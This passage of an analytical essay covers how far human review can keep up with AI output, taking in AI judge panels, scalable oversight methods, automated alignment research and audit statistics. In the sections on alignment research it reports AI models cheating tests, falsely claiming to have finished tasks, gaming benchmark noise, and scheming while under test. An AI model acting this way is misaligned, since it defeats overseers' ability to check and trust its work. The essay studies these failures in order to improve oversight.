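For six of the nine models, removing just that model raised the panel's accuracy on the main task. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. This figure is probably too high because it is the largest of nine estimates, and its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 2.6 points. A gain still makes sense, because judges who share a mistake each get a vote and can together outvote those who got the answer right.

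Agreement is also weak evidence that the panel is right. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges were independent, they would all be wrong together about 0.02% of the time.

Simple fixes did little. Models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same developer, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. With one exception, statistical methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The exception was unstable, doing better on one task but worse than a plain majority vote on another.

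Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people isn't necessarily wrong. But the panel still counted as only 2.7 judges on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. A bigger limitation is that all four tasks involve choosing from a short list, and Kohli notes that correlations may differ in code review or when judges assess longer work. In peer review, at least, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers lacked human reviewers' diversity of perspectives.

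The formula also shows why adding a person to an AI panel can help more than adding another similar model. At r = 0.39, a tenth model raises the effective number of judges by only 0.03. A person who is as accurate as each model but makes unrelated errors would raise it by one, if the team weighted the scores properly. The real gain is smaller because people and models find some of the same cases hard, and smaller still if the person reads the AI verdicts first.

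### Earlier scores and other opinions

AI judges can also be influenced by what they are shown alongside the work they are scoring. A system that revises a patch until it passes may include the last score when it asks for a new one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note. The note described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers chose at random from values below the pass mark of 4.

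Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. The largest effect relative to the spread of a model's scores was 0.71 standard deviations, for a small Llama model, while another Llama model's scores barely changed. The effect was weakest for code review, averaging 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other three kinds of text.

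Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on one summary, where the note had lowered the score by 0.43 points. Telling the model to assess each criterion separately before scoring increased the drop to 0.63. When they instead warned it to ignore the note, the drop was 0.46.

The warning worked better in a second experiment, where GPT-4.1 checked marketing messages for compliance with a company's rules. Seeing a wrong label from an earlier check lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% on 219 messages. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the label. The obvious remedy is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

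Using an earlier score isn't always a mistake, since a genuine score contains information. But a second verdict that relies on the first is no longer an independent check, and the same is true of human reviewers in a cascade. The scoring experiment used only low scores, so it can't show whether a high score would lead a reviewer to pass a bad text.

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six AI judges rate the same answers with and without seeing what six named people had supposedly said about the question. Seeing these opinions changed the ratings, but not in the same direction for every judge, so an average over the judges could hide the effect. Guerra and colleagues recommend running judges with and without such context and reporting each judge's results separately. They also cite research in which persuasive cues, including majority opinions, raised AI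 judges' scores for incorrect mathematical solutions.

Their check of the rating scale may matter more for evaluation capacity. The judges rated known-correct answers 4 or 5 out of 5 in 97.5% of cases when they could see the correct answer, and in 73.3% when they could not. Reviewers of new research have no answer key, so tests that supply one make AI judges look more reliable than they would be at reviewing new research.

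Letting judges see each other's verdicts can also make their errors more alike. If that raised the average correlation in a panel of nine from 0.39 to 0.6, the effective number of judges would fall from 2.2 to 1.6.

### Authors who write for the reviewer

People can also deliberately deceive AI reviewers. Ananya (2026) reports on this problem in the *Science News* article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. King and Worthington list manipulation among the known concerns about AI review, along with excessive leniency and a failure to reward novelty.

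A trick that fools one human referee may fail on the next, but if many journals use the same AI model, a trick that works once may work at all of them. Authors can also test their papers on the model before submitting. If an AI reviewer passes 5% of bad papers and each rewrite gets an independent chance, an author who tries 20 versions of a bad paper has a 64% chance of finding one that passes. The chances are not independent in practice, because the reviewer will often object to the same flaw each time, but bad papers would still get through more often than the false-positive rate measured on single submissions.

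This limits what journals can learn from King and Worthington's results. The rapidPeer authors wanted advice from human experts and had no reason to write for an AI reviewer. Authors will have a reason to do so once an AI verdict affects whether their papers are published.

King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official review prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review with their paper. In Turner's summary of the proposal, the editor would also see a second AI review from a private prompt and would call in human reviewers for hard cases. Keeping the second prompt private makes it harder for authors to practise against that review, but this helps less if the same model writes both reviews, because they will share many errors.

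### The work left for people

Someone still has to find out how often the AI reviewer is wrong. Suppose a team tests it on N candidates known to be bad, and it correctly rejects them all. The team can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below f if

(1 − f)ᴺ ≤ 0.05.

Showing that an AI reviewer passes fewer than 5% of bad candidates requires testing it on 59 of them. Showing that it passes fewer than 0.2%, roughly the rate the first section's checker needed when only 1% of candidates were good, requires about 1,500. If people need an hour to confirm that each candidate is bad, the larger test takes about 1,500 hours of work, and more if the reviewer passes even one of them.

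Inserting known faults into good work is quicker, but inserted faults may be easier to find than those that AI systems produce. The test cases should also be new, because an AI reviewer may have been trained on older papers or on later work that corrected them. King and Worthington checked for this problem in their study.

The team must also repeat the measurement whenever the model producing the candidates changes. More AI judges can't replace most of this work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the amount of human-checked data needed by more than half.

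The work of testing AI reviewers grows with the number of new models and new kinds of task, not with the number of candidates. If people spent 1,500 hours testing an AI reviewer that could then handle 100,000 similar patches, each of which would take a person an hour, they would do 1.5% of the work of reviewing the patches themselves. For 2,000 patches, they would do 75%. AI reviewers can therefore supply a lot of capacity for routine, high-volume work, but much less for small batches of unusual work such as new research.

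People also have to settle disputes between AI reviewers, and there may be many. In Kohli's main test, at least one of the nine models disagreed with the others on 681 of the 1,000 pairs. Those pairs contained about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. Sending all 681 pairs to people could catch 90% of the mistakes but would save only 32% of the human work, and it would miss the 29 mistakes on which all the models agreed. The test deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so routine work should produce fewer disputes.

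Authors will dispute some AI comments as well. CMU's benchmark of 78 papers compared three AI reviewing tools by number of comments and by precision, the share of comments that the benchmark counts as good. CMU's own tool made 4.7 comments per paper with a precision of 95.5%, while the other two made 11.1 and 18.6 with precisions of 59.8% and 57.6%. That works out to about 0.2, 4.5 and 7.9 bad comments per paper, respectively. Many journals require authors to answer every comment, and an editor has to decide who is right. AAAI-26 did not require authors to answer its AI reviews point by point. Li found no study that measured how AI reviews affect a normal review cycle.

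## Do scalable oversight methods remove the limit?

When AI reviewers judge output, people still have to test the reviewers and decide cases where they disagree. Scalable oversight methods keep a person as the judge but are meant to reduce what that person has to judge. The three best-known methods, all from 2018, are debate (Irving, Christiano and Amodei), iterated amplification (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei) and recursive reward modelling (Leike and colleagues).

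| Method | What the person judges | How human effort grows | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | One disputed step | In theory, with the logarithm of the task's size | A debater can find the flaw, and the person can recognise it |
| Iterated amplification | Small parts of the task | In proportion to the task, unless AI takes over most parts | The parts make sense alone and combine correctly |
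| Recursive reward modelling | The whole output, with AI help | Little per judgement, but each harder level needs new judgements | The person notices when the AI help is wrong |

### One disputed step

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The person doesn't have to solve the problem, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues hoped debate would favour the truth, since a convincing lie should be harder to tell than to refute.

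Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge might need to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a long computation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. If the computation has s steps with two inputs each, the judge reads at most

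log₂ s + 3

bits, or yes-or-no facts. Identifying Bob's step takes log₂ s of them, and the other three are the step's claimed result and its two inputs. That is about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion, so doubling the task adds only one.

The calculation assumes that Bob finds a false step whenever there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give their debaters unlimited computing power, which real AI systems lack. A dishonest debater may be able to build a long argument whose flaw the opponent can't find in reasonable time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it leaves the judge with no particular step to check.

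Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider how easily Bob can find errors in Alice's argument by searching. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error by checking one of the 66 at random, and 16 picks would almost certainly find one. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

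If a paper is too complicated for a person to judge, the debaters break it down again until they reach something simple enough. With a 1 in 4 chance at each of five levels, Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom about once in 1,000 debates. Being 99% sure of exposing Alice would then take about 4,700 debates, each ending in a human judgement. Checking every branch, with 99 parts at each level, would take about 9.5 billion judgements, but 4,700 is still a lot of work for one claim. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Developers could train an AI to predict those verdicts, but then people would have to test that AI.

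The rule against sensitive arguments also excludes many good arguments. A proof with 100 essential steps is as sensitive as an argument can be, because one false step invalidates it. Debating such a proof saves effort only if Bob can tell where the mistake is.

### What human judges gained from debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on debate that involved 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The judges, recruited online, chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. Other participants talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for the true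 statement in half of the sessions and the false one in the rest.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. Based on the percentages, that group had only about 92 judges, too few to rule out a true rate of 50%. Some of the improvement may also have come from judges who guessed wrong the first time and then guessed again, which would move a low average toward 50%.

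Combining votes seems a better use of extra judges than discussion. Small groups that discussed the debate for three to ten minutes had an accuracy of 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. Confidence also helps identify the better verdicts. Among judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but only 28% of judgements reached that level of confidence.

These judges had to read at most 600 words about a simple factual question. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to tasks that require many steps of reasoning. In earlier work they cite, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but when AI judges had the same information as the debaters, debate often did no better than letting the judges answer alone.

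*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) measured how long people took with a related method, in which they judge an AI's critique of an answer rather than the answer itself. On one English test, people took 22.4 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15.5 minutes to judge critiques. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, they were right 53% of the time when judging a small model's answers and 56% when judging its critiques. The time saved on the English test, about a third, is useful but far less than debate should save in theory. Testing that theory would require tasks of very different lengths.

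The judge's task also gets harder as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites research that compared several forms of oversight with the same gap in ability between overseer and AI. Debate succeeded most often, but every form succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

Another concern is that debate rewards persuasion. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead asked two AI systems to work together to find the source of their disagreement, and to change their answers if the evidence warranted it. Weaker AI models, which stood in for non-expert people, then judged correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. The judge has less to do when the two systems agree, but if they agree on a wrong answer, the judge sees no dispute to examine.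 Jiang and colleagues also assume that both systems are honest.

### Many small judgements

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new AI to imitate the person and assistants working together. This AI becomes the assistant for harder questions, and the process repeats.

Splitting a task makes each judgement easier but does not by itself save human time. If a report contains 1,000 small claims and each takes six minutes to judge, the work takes 100 hours, and a report twice as long takes 200. People save time when AI handles most of the parts and people judge only enough to train and test the AI. Human effort then depends mainly on the number of different kinds of parts rather than the total number of parts.

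This saving is real only if the AI is extremely reliable on each part. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 parts and the AI gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right. Spot checks offer little protection, because if one part is wrong, a person who checks 100 at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. Each part must also make sense without the rest of the task.

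*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of decomposition with human participants, using only questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low initial confidence. The model split each question into parts and answered them. People supplied their own answers to the parts on which the model was less than 80% confident, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

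Compared with people who had no help, this raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions that required searching for facts, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on very difficult academic questions. It made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model broke down the content of each conversation instead of the question of whether a speaker was being deceptive. Deception may be visible only when someone compares different parts of a conversation, so a person who sees one part at a time can miss it.

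### Judging with AI help

In recursive reward modelling, a person judges the whole output with help from AI assistants. To judge a long program, for example, a person might use one assistant to summarise it, another to look for security flaws and a third to write tests. Developers train these assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. They then use the assisted judgements to train a reward model for harder tasks, and use that model to help produce the next generation of assistants.

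Human effort per judgement could stay about the same as tasks grow, because the assistants do more of the work. But people have to make new judgements at each level of difficulty. They also have to notice when an assistant is wrong, or its mistakes will enter the training of the next one.

Xu and colleagues' other experiment suggests that this is difficult. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to a question, with a short explanation of each. On the same low-confidence questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Where the model was right, this help raised their accuracy by 17.4 points. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People improved mostly by accepting correct suggestions, which is of little use for catching the AI's mistakes.

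*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports better results in a more structured task. Reviewers use a list of legal requirements to check court cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant has not responded. People working with an AI assistant did better than people working alone and, for most requirements, better than the AI. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted a few that unassisted reviewers had avoided. Having a definite requirement to check probably makes it easier to notice a wrong recommendation.

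### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal proof comes closest to removing the limit. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own language, so a longer proof doesn't take a person more time to check. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s about how hard certain calculations are. Aaronson (2026) notes in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean.

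Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Lean's conventions can make a formula that looks right describe a different problem. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and it defines any number divided by 0 as 0. The work this check takes depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. These may fill only a page or two for a famous conjecture, but a full specification of a large program can be very long, and there is no agreed formal definition of a safe AI system.

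Checking a proof also doesn't mean that anyone understands it. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, understanding. In their view, AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as benchmarks. New submission rules at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, respond to a similar concern about authors who don't understand their own results.

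For some purposes the lack of understanding does little harm. An engineer can rely on a checked theorem about an encryption method without following its proof. But people need to understand the mathematics to decide whether the theorem's assumptions fit a real system, or which problem to work on next, and they still learn it at human speed.

### Errors where reviewers don't look

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is a much harder case. AI developers hope AI systems will do a growing share of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment that the next AI is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research aren't scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own).

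Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear test and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. When developers train an AI on human approval of such work, the training removes only the mistakes that people notice. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look, much as most of the errors left after review in the earlier example of a faulty program were hidden ones.

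AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being examined that it is in a test. As AI systems produce more research, the total number of errors grows, and reviewers under pressure to work quickly are more likely to miss each one.

No one knows how often this happens. Bowkis and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when it faced impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of attempts. These figures show that AI systems produce misleading work, but not that reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research, because researchers caught these cases.

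### Ten papers with one assumption

Reviewers could still reach the wrong conclusion even if every paper were sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Suppose reviewers start with a 50% probability that the AI is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If ten papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory they share is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The probability is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, which is about fifty times as high. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Panels of AI judges that share errors have the same problem, because adding more judges eventually stops increasing the effective number of judges.

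Debate and decomposition don't yet solve this problem because they assume that combining the parts is straightforward. In a typical debate, the parts are true-or-false steps in a deductive argument, and the conclusion follows if they are all true. In a safety assessment, each part is a probability, and the answer depends on how the uncertainties are related. In Li and colleagues' example, Bob can discover that some of the 66 papers are wrong. But if all of them are competent studies that share a doubtful assumption, examining them one at a time won't reveal that counting papers is a poor way to decide.

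Bob could challenge the claim that the papers are independent, which would work if he recognised the shared assumption and the judge could tell how much it mattered. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some connections will be unknown, and that several papers can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them appear related. Ten papers form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, so checking every group soon becomes impractical. Experts may also disagree about how much a single experiment matters, even when they consider that question alone.

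Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. They also suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, to test how much of the research those studies preserved. People would have fewer results to read and fewer connections to consider, although the new studies could still rest on the old assumption.

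### Doesn't bad work usually fail?

Bad work in most fields eventually fails visibly, as when a software patch breaks the build. An employer can often wait for the results and pay only for success, without understanding how the AI achieved it. Scientists also correct their errors over time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea.

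Alignment may be an exception because the decisive failure could be discovered too late to correct. If a developer released a dangerous AI because of a mistaken assessment, the AI might do severe damage before anyone found the mistake. A scheming AI would also have a reason to behave well during testing. But Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions or act in obviously deceptive ways. Researchers can learn from these failures, but they don't know whether those lessons will apply to more capable systems.

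Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, proposes that automation start with the research people can best evaluate. Some alignment research resembles ordinary science, where researchers can run experiments or check the mathematics. Other work is conceptual, such as identifying new dangers or judging an overall safety strategy, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, then use a great deal of it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work.

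Researchers could test scalable oversight methods by keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then checking whether physicists from other specialities can use debate or decomposition to reach those results with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. Carlsmith doubts that these methods would let a large team of untrained online workers evaluate new string theory, but here experts would only need to judge research at the level of the best human researchers, not far beyond it.

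This plan is a reasonable place to start, but people still need a reason to trust the experiments. The post *Automation collapse* argues that if people check AI-written safety methods only by their test results, they need a convincing argument that the tests would catch an unsafe system. Making that argument takes as much human scrutiny as a safety method people had designed themselves. If they read the AI's reasoning instead, they again have to evaluate work that may be too difficult for them. Carlsmith also accepts that combining many experimental results into one judgement of risk is partly conceptual, and Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to cause problems at this step.

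### AI agents that train models to behave

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026, shows how well automation can work when researchers can measure success. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests, in small open models. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

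The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. A benchmark's contribution was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method earned credit only if it improved every score. They also hid another benchmark from the agents and rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

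For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all cases they reduced bad behaviour in conversations that an AI auditor invented.

For comparison, 28 alignment researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the highest of so many noisy scores inflates the agents' result, and they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

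The agents also exploited that noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might do more damage.

The test of general abilities also had a weakness. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but each method passed because its own drop was within the margin of error. If the methods had no real effect and the ten tests were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The tests weren't fully independent, since several methods used the same starting model, but the ten drops together suggest a real loss that the individual tests missed.

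Chen and colleagues chose these behaviours partly because of Bowkis and colleagues' warning. They judged methods by benchmark scores rather than a person's impression, so the study doesn't test the kind of research that worries Bowkis and colleagues most. It does show that human work doesn't have to grow with the number of methods. The researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark they considered, and could then use it to score any number of methods. But agents that try enough methods will eventually find some that succeed by luck or by exploiting a benchmark's flaws, so people have to keep making new tests. Agents also have no score to improve when no one has yet recognised a kind of failure or worked out how to measure it.

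## How should a fixed amount of human review be spent?

*The Novelty Bottleneck* argued that human effort must grow with output because any meaningful check inspects some fraction of the work. Random audits weaken that argument. By the same formula used to test an AI reviewer, a team that checks 299 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%). This holds whether the AI system produced ten thousand outputs or ten million.

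The table shows how long such audits would take five reviewers who each check eight outputs a day.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.5 days |
| 1% | 299 | 7.5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 days |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 300 years |

Sampling can therefore control common errors, such as wrong citations in routine reports, but it offers almost no protection against rare ones, such as the one patch in a million that deletes every customer's data.

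An audit also removes only the errors it finds. At an error rate just under 1%, ten million outputs still contain nearly 100,000 bad ones. If the team wants to limit the number of bad outputs rather than the rate, its audits have to grow with the batch. To rule out 100 or more bad outputs, it must check about 3% of the batch and find no errors, which means 294 checks in a batch of 10,000 and about 2,950 in a batch of 100,000.

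These figures assume that every check comes back clean and that reviewers would notice any error. If the team finds one bad output, it needs 473 checks in total to show that the rate is below 1%. If reviewers notice only 70% of errors, like the radiologists reading mammograms in the clinic, 299 clean checks show only that the rate is below about 1.4%. If they catch only a fifth, as with the hidden errors in the earlier example, the limit rises to 5%. No number of checks is enough for errors that no reviewer can recognise, which Bowkis and colleagues fear most in alignment research.

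### Long documents and short checks

A similar problem arises within a single document, where one false claim may be enough to mislead the reader. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a reviewer who checks b randomly chosen claims out of n and passes the document if all of them are true. If an unreliable document contains f false claims, the reviewer misses them all with probability

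q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. A reliable document always passes. If a share p of documents are reliable, the predictive value of a pass is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose half of all documents are reliable, the others contain two false claims each, and the reviewer has time to check five claims. In a document with 10 claims, the reviewer misses both false ones 22% of the time, so a document that passes is 82% likely to be reliable. With 80 claims, the reviewer misses both 88% of the time, so a document that passes is only 53% likely to be reliable, compared with 50% before review. The share of documents that pass also rises from 61% to 94%, which a manager could easily mistake for better quality.

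Keeping the predictive value at 80% takes 5 checks for the short document and 40 for the long one. This is the same problem as limiting the number of bad outputs in a batch, because the reviewer wants to rule out even one or two false claims rather than a high rate of them. If a fifth of all claims are false regardless of length, the predictive value falls only from 82% to 76%.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on documents they assembled from fact-checking datasets, and the results matched it closely. But the simulated reviewer had the correct label for every claim it checked, so the tests mainly confirm the formula's arithmetic.

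Under the model, if an unreliable document does four times as much harm as a reliable one does good, the reviewer should accept only documents that are at least 80% likely to be reliable. Five checks are enough to reach that threshold for the short document but not for the long one. When an employee can produce a 50-page report in half an hour, the easiest remedy may be a page limit.

### Letting a screen choose

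Reviewers can find more faults by using an automated screen to choose what they read than by reading at random. *Epistemic Throughput* calculates how much the screen can help. The screen gives a rough score to each of K candidates, and people inspect the B with the highest scores. A share p of the candidates are worth inspecting, for example because they contain a fault. The screen's quality, J, is the average amount of information, in bits, that a score gives about whether its candidate is worth inspecting.

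The paper's main result limits the hit rate, the share of inspected candidates that were worth inspecting, to at most

p + 0.59√(JK/B).

The square root arises because choosing by score can't use more information than the scores contain. Raising the hit rate by d uses at least 2.9d² bits per candidate inspected. The screen supplies J bits per candidate scored, or JK/B per candidate inspected. Setting 2.9d² equal to JK/B and solving for d gives the second term.

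Suppose people can inspect 100 of 10,000 patches and 1% of the patches are faulty. A perfect screen would have a J of about 0.08 bits. With a very weak screen, whose J is 0.001 bits, the hit rate could be at most about 20%, compared with 1% if people chose patches at random. Scoring four times as many patches would at most double the screen's contribution.

In practice the gain may be much smaller than this limit. For example, two screens might each supply 0.001 bits. The first gives faulty patches slightly higher scores on average, with all scores following bell curves. The second flags 1.5% of the faulty patches and no good ones. With 10,000 patches and 100 inspections, about 2.5% of inspections find a fault under either screen. With a million patches and the same 100 inspections, the first screen raises that share to only 4%. The second flags about 150 faulty patches, so all 100 inspections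 find a fault.

*Epistemic Throughput* proves the general version of this contrast. If the scores have light tails, as in a bell curve, the gain from screening grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates screened. If extreme scores are common enough, the gain grows as a power of that number. The paper suggests doubling the pool as a practical test. If the few best candidates don't noticeably improve, further screening is unlikely to help much. For software, a screen that makes a program crash is probably more useful than one that rates every patch for suspiciousness.

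The theory doesn't account for adversaries, who can write candidates that score well on the screen. It also assumes that an inspection reveals whether the candidate was worth inspecting. Even without adversaries, a screen will miss some kinds of candidates worth inspecting, and a team that reads only what the screen selects will never discover them. Some random audits are worth keeping for this reason.

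The paper also recommends publishing inspection results in a form that others can reuse. This would help with security reports, where several people often find the same flaw and different maintainers assess it separately.

### Caps on submissions

Journals and conferences can also try to reduce the number of papers that reach their reviewers. STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, allows each author at most five papers for its 2027 meeting. ICLR set a limit of 20 for 2027, or one for authors who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in journals, has limited each submitter to two a month since 1 October 2026.

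| | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| STOC (2026 and 2027) | about 800 | 1,665 |
| ICLR (2026 and 2027) | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| arXiv (September and October 2026) | 40,363 | 42,152 |

The ICLR figures and the earlier STOC figure come from STOC's explanation of its policies. The 2027 STOC figure comes from STOC's list of submissions. arXiv's September total comes from Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), and its October total comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

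Submissions rose despite every cap, but they might have risen more without the caps. STOC had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new policies. October is a day longer than September, so arXiv's daily submission rate rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to tell whether the cap caused the slowdown.

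A cap on submissions per author affects only authors who would exceed it. Suppose 1,000 authors submit one paper each and 20 authors submit ten each, for a total of 1,200. A limit of five reduces this to 1,100. If AI then lets the 1,000 ordinary authors write two papers each, the total rises to 2,100 without anyone exceeding the limit. A cap of one would prevent this, but it would turn away much more good work.

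Submission caps give authors a reason to choose their best work, so the people who know the work best do some of the evaluation. This may help arXiv with what it calls thin papers and "salami" papers, in which authors split one study into several. According to 闻 (2026), rejected papers count toward the limit because they too take up moderators' time.

Submission limits affect some researchers more than others. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that arXiv's limit applies to the person who submits a paper rather than to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, which a productive researcher who works alone can't do. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since January, first-time arXiv submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. ICLR's limits allow an established author up to twenty submissions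 and a new author one.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now sets the pace of science by how much time its volunteer moderators have. This is a fair description of the policy, but without a cap, the shortage of moderators' time would cause longer delays or more careless moderation. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

STOC also makes authors do more for each paper. They must put their names on it, post it publicly and record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they can reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. Watching every talk would take the committee roughly 700 hours, but a reviewer who rejects a paper after five minutes of a confusing talk avoids a long read. The talk tests whether an author understands the work, which a well-written paper no longer shows. It could also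 penalise nervous speakers, and named submissions let reviewers favour people they have heard of. Authors can ask for exceptions, and the organisers describe all these policies as experiments.

### Fees and lotteries

Bichler and Gopal's model of peer review implies that fees would discourage weak submissions. Suppose a valid bug report earns $500. Someone whose AI-written report has a 2% chance of being valid expects to earn $10, so a $20 fee would deter them. A researcher whose report has a 50% chance expects $250 and would still send it. Refunding the fee for valid reports would lower the researcher's average cost to $10 and still deter the first sender.

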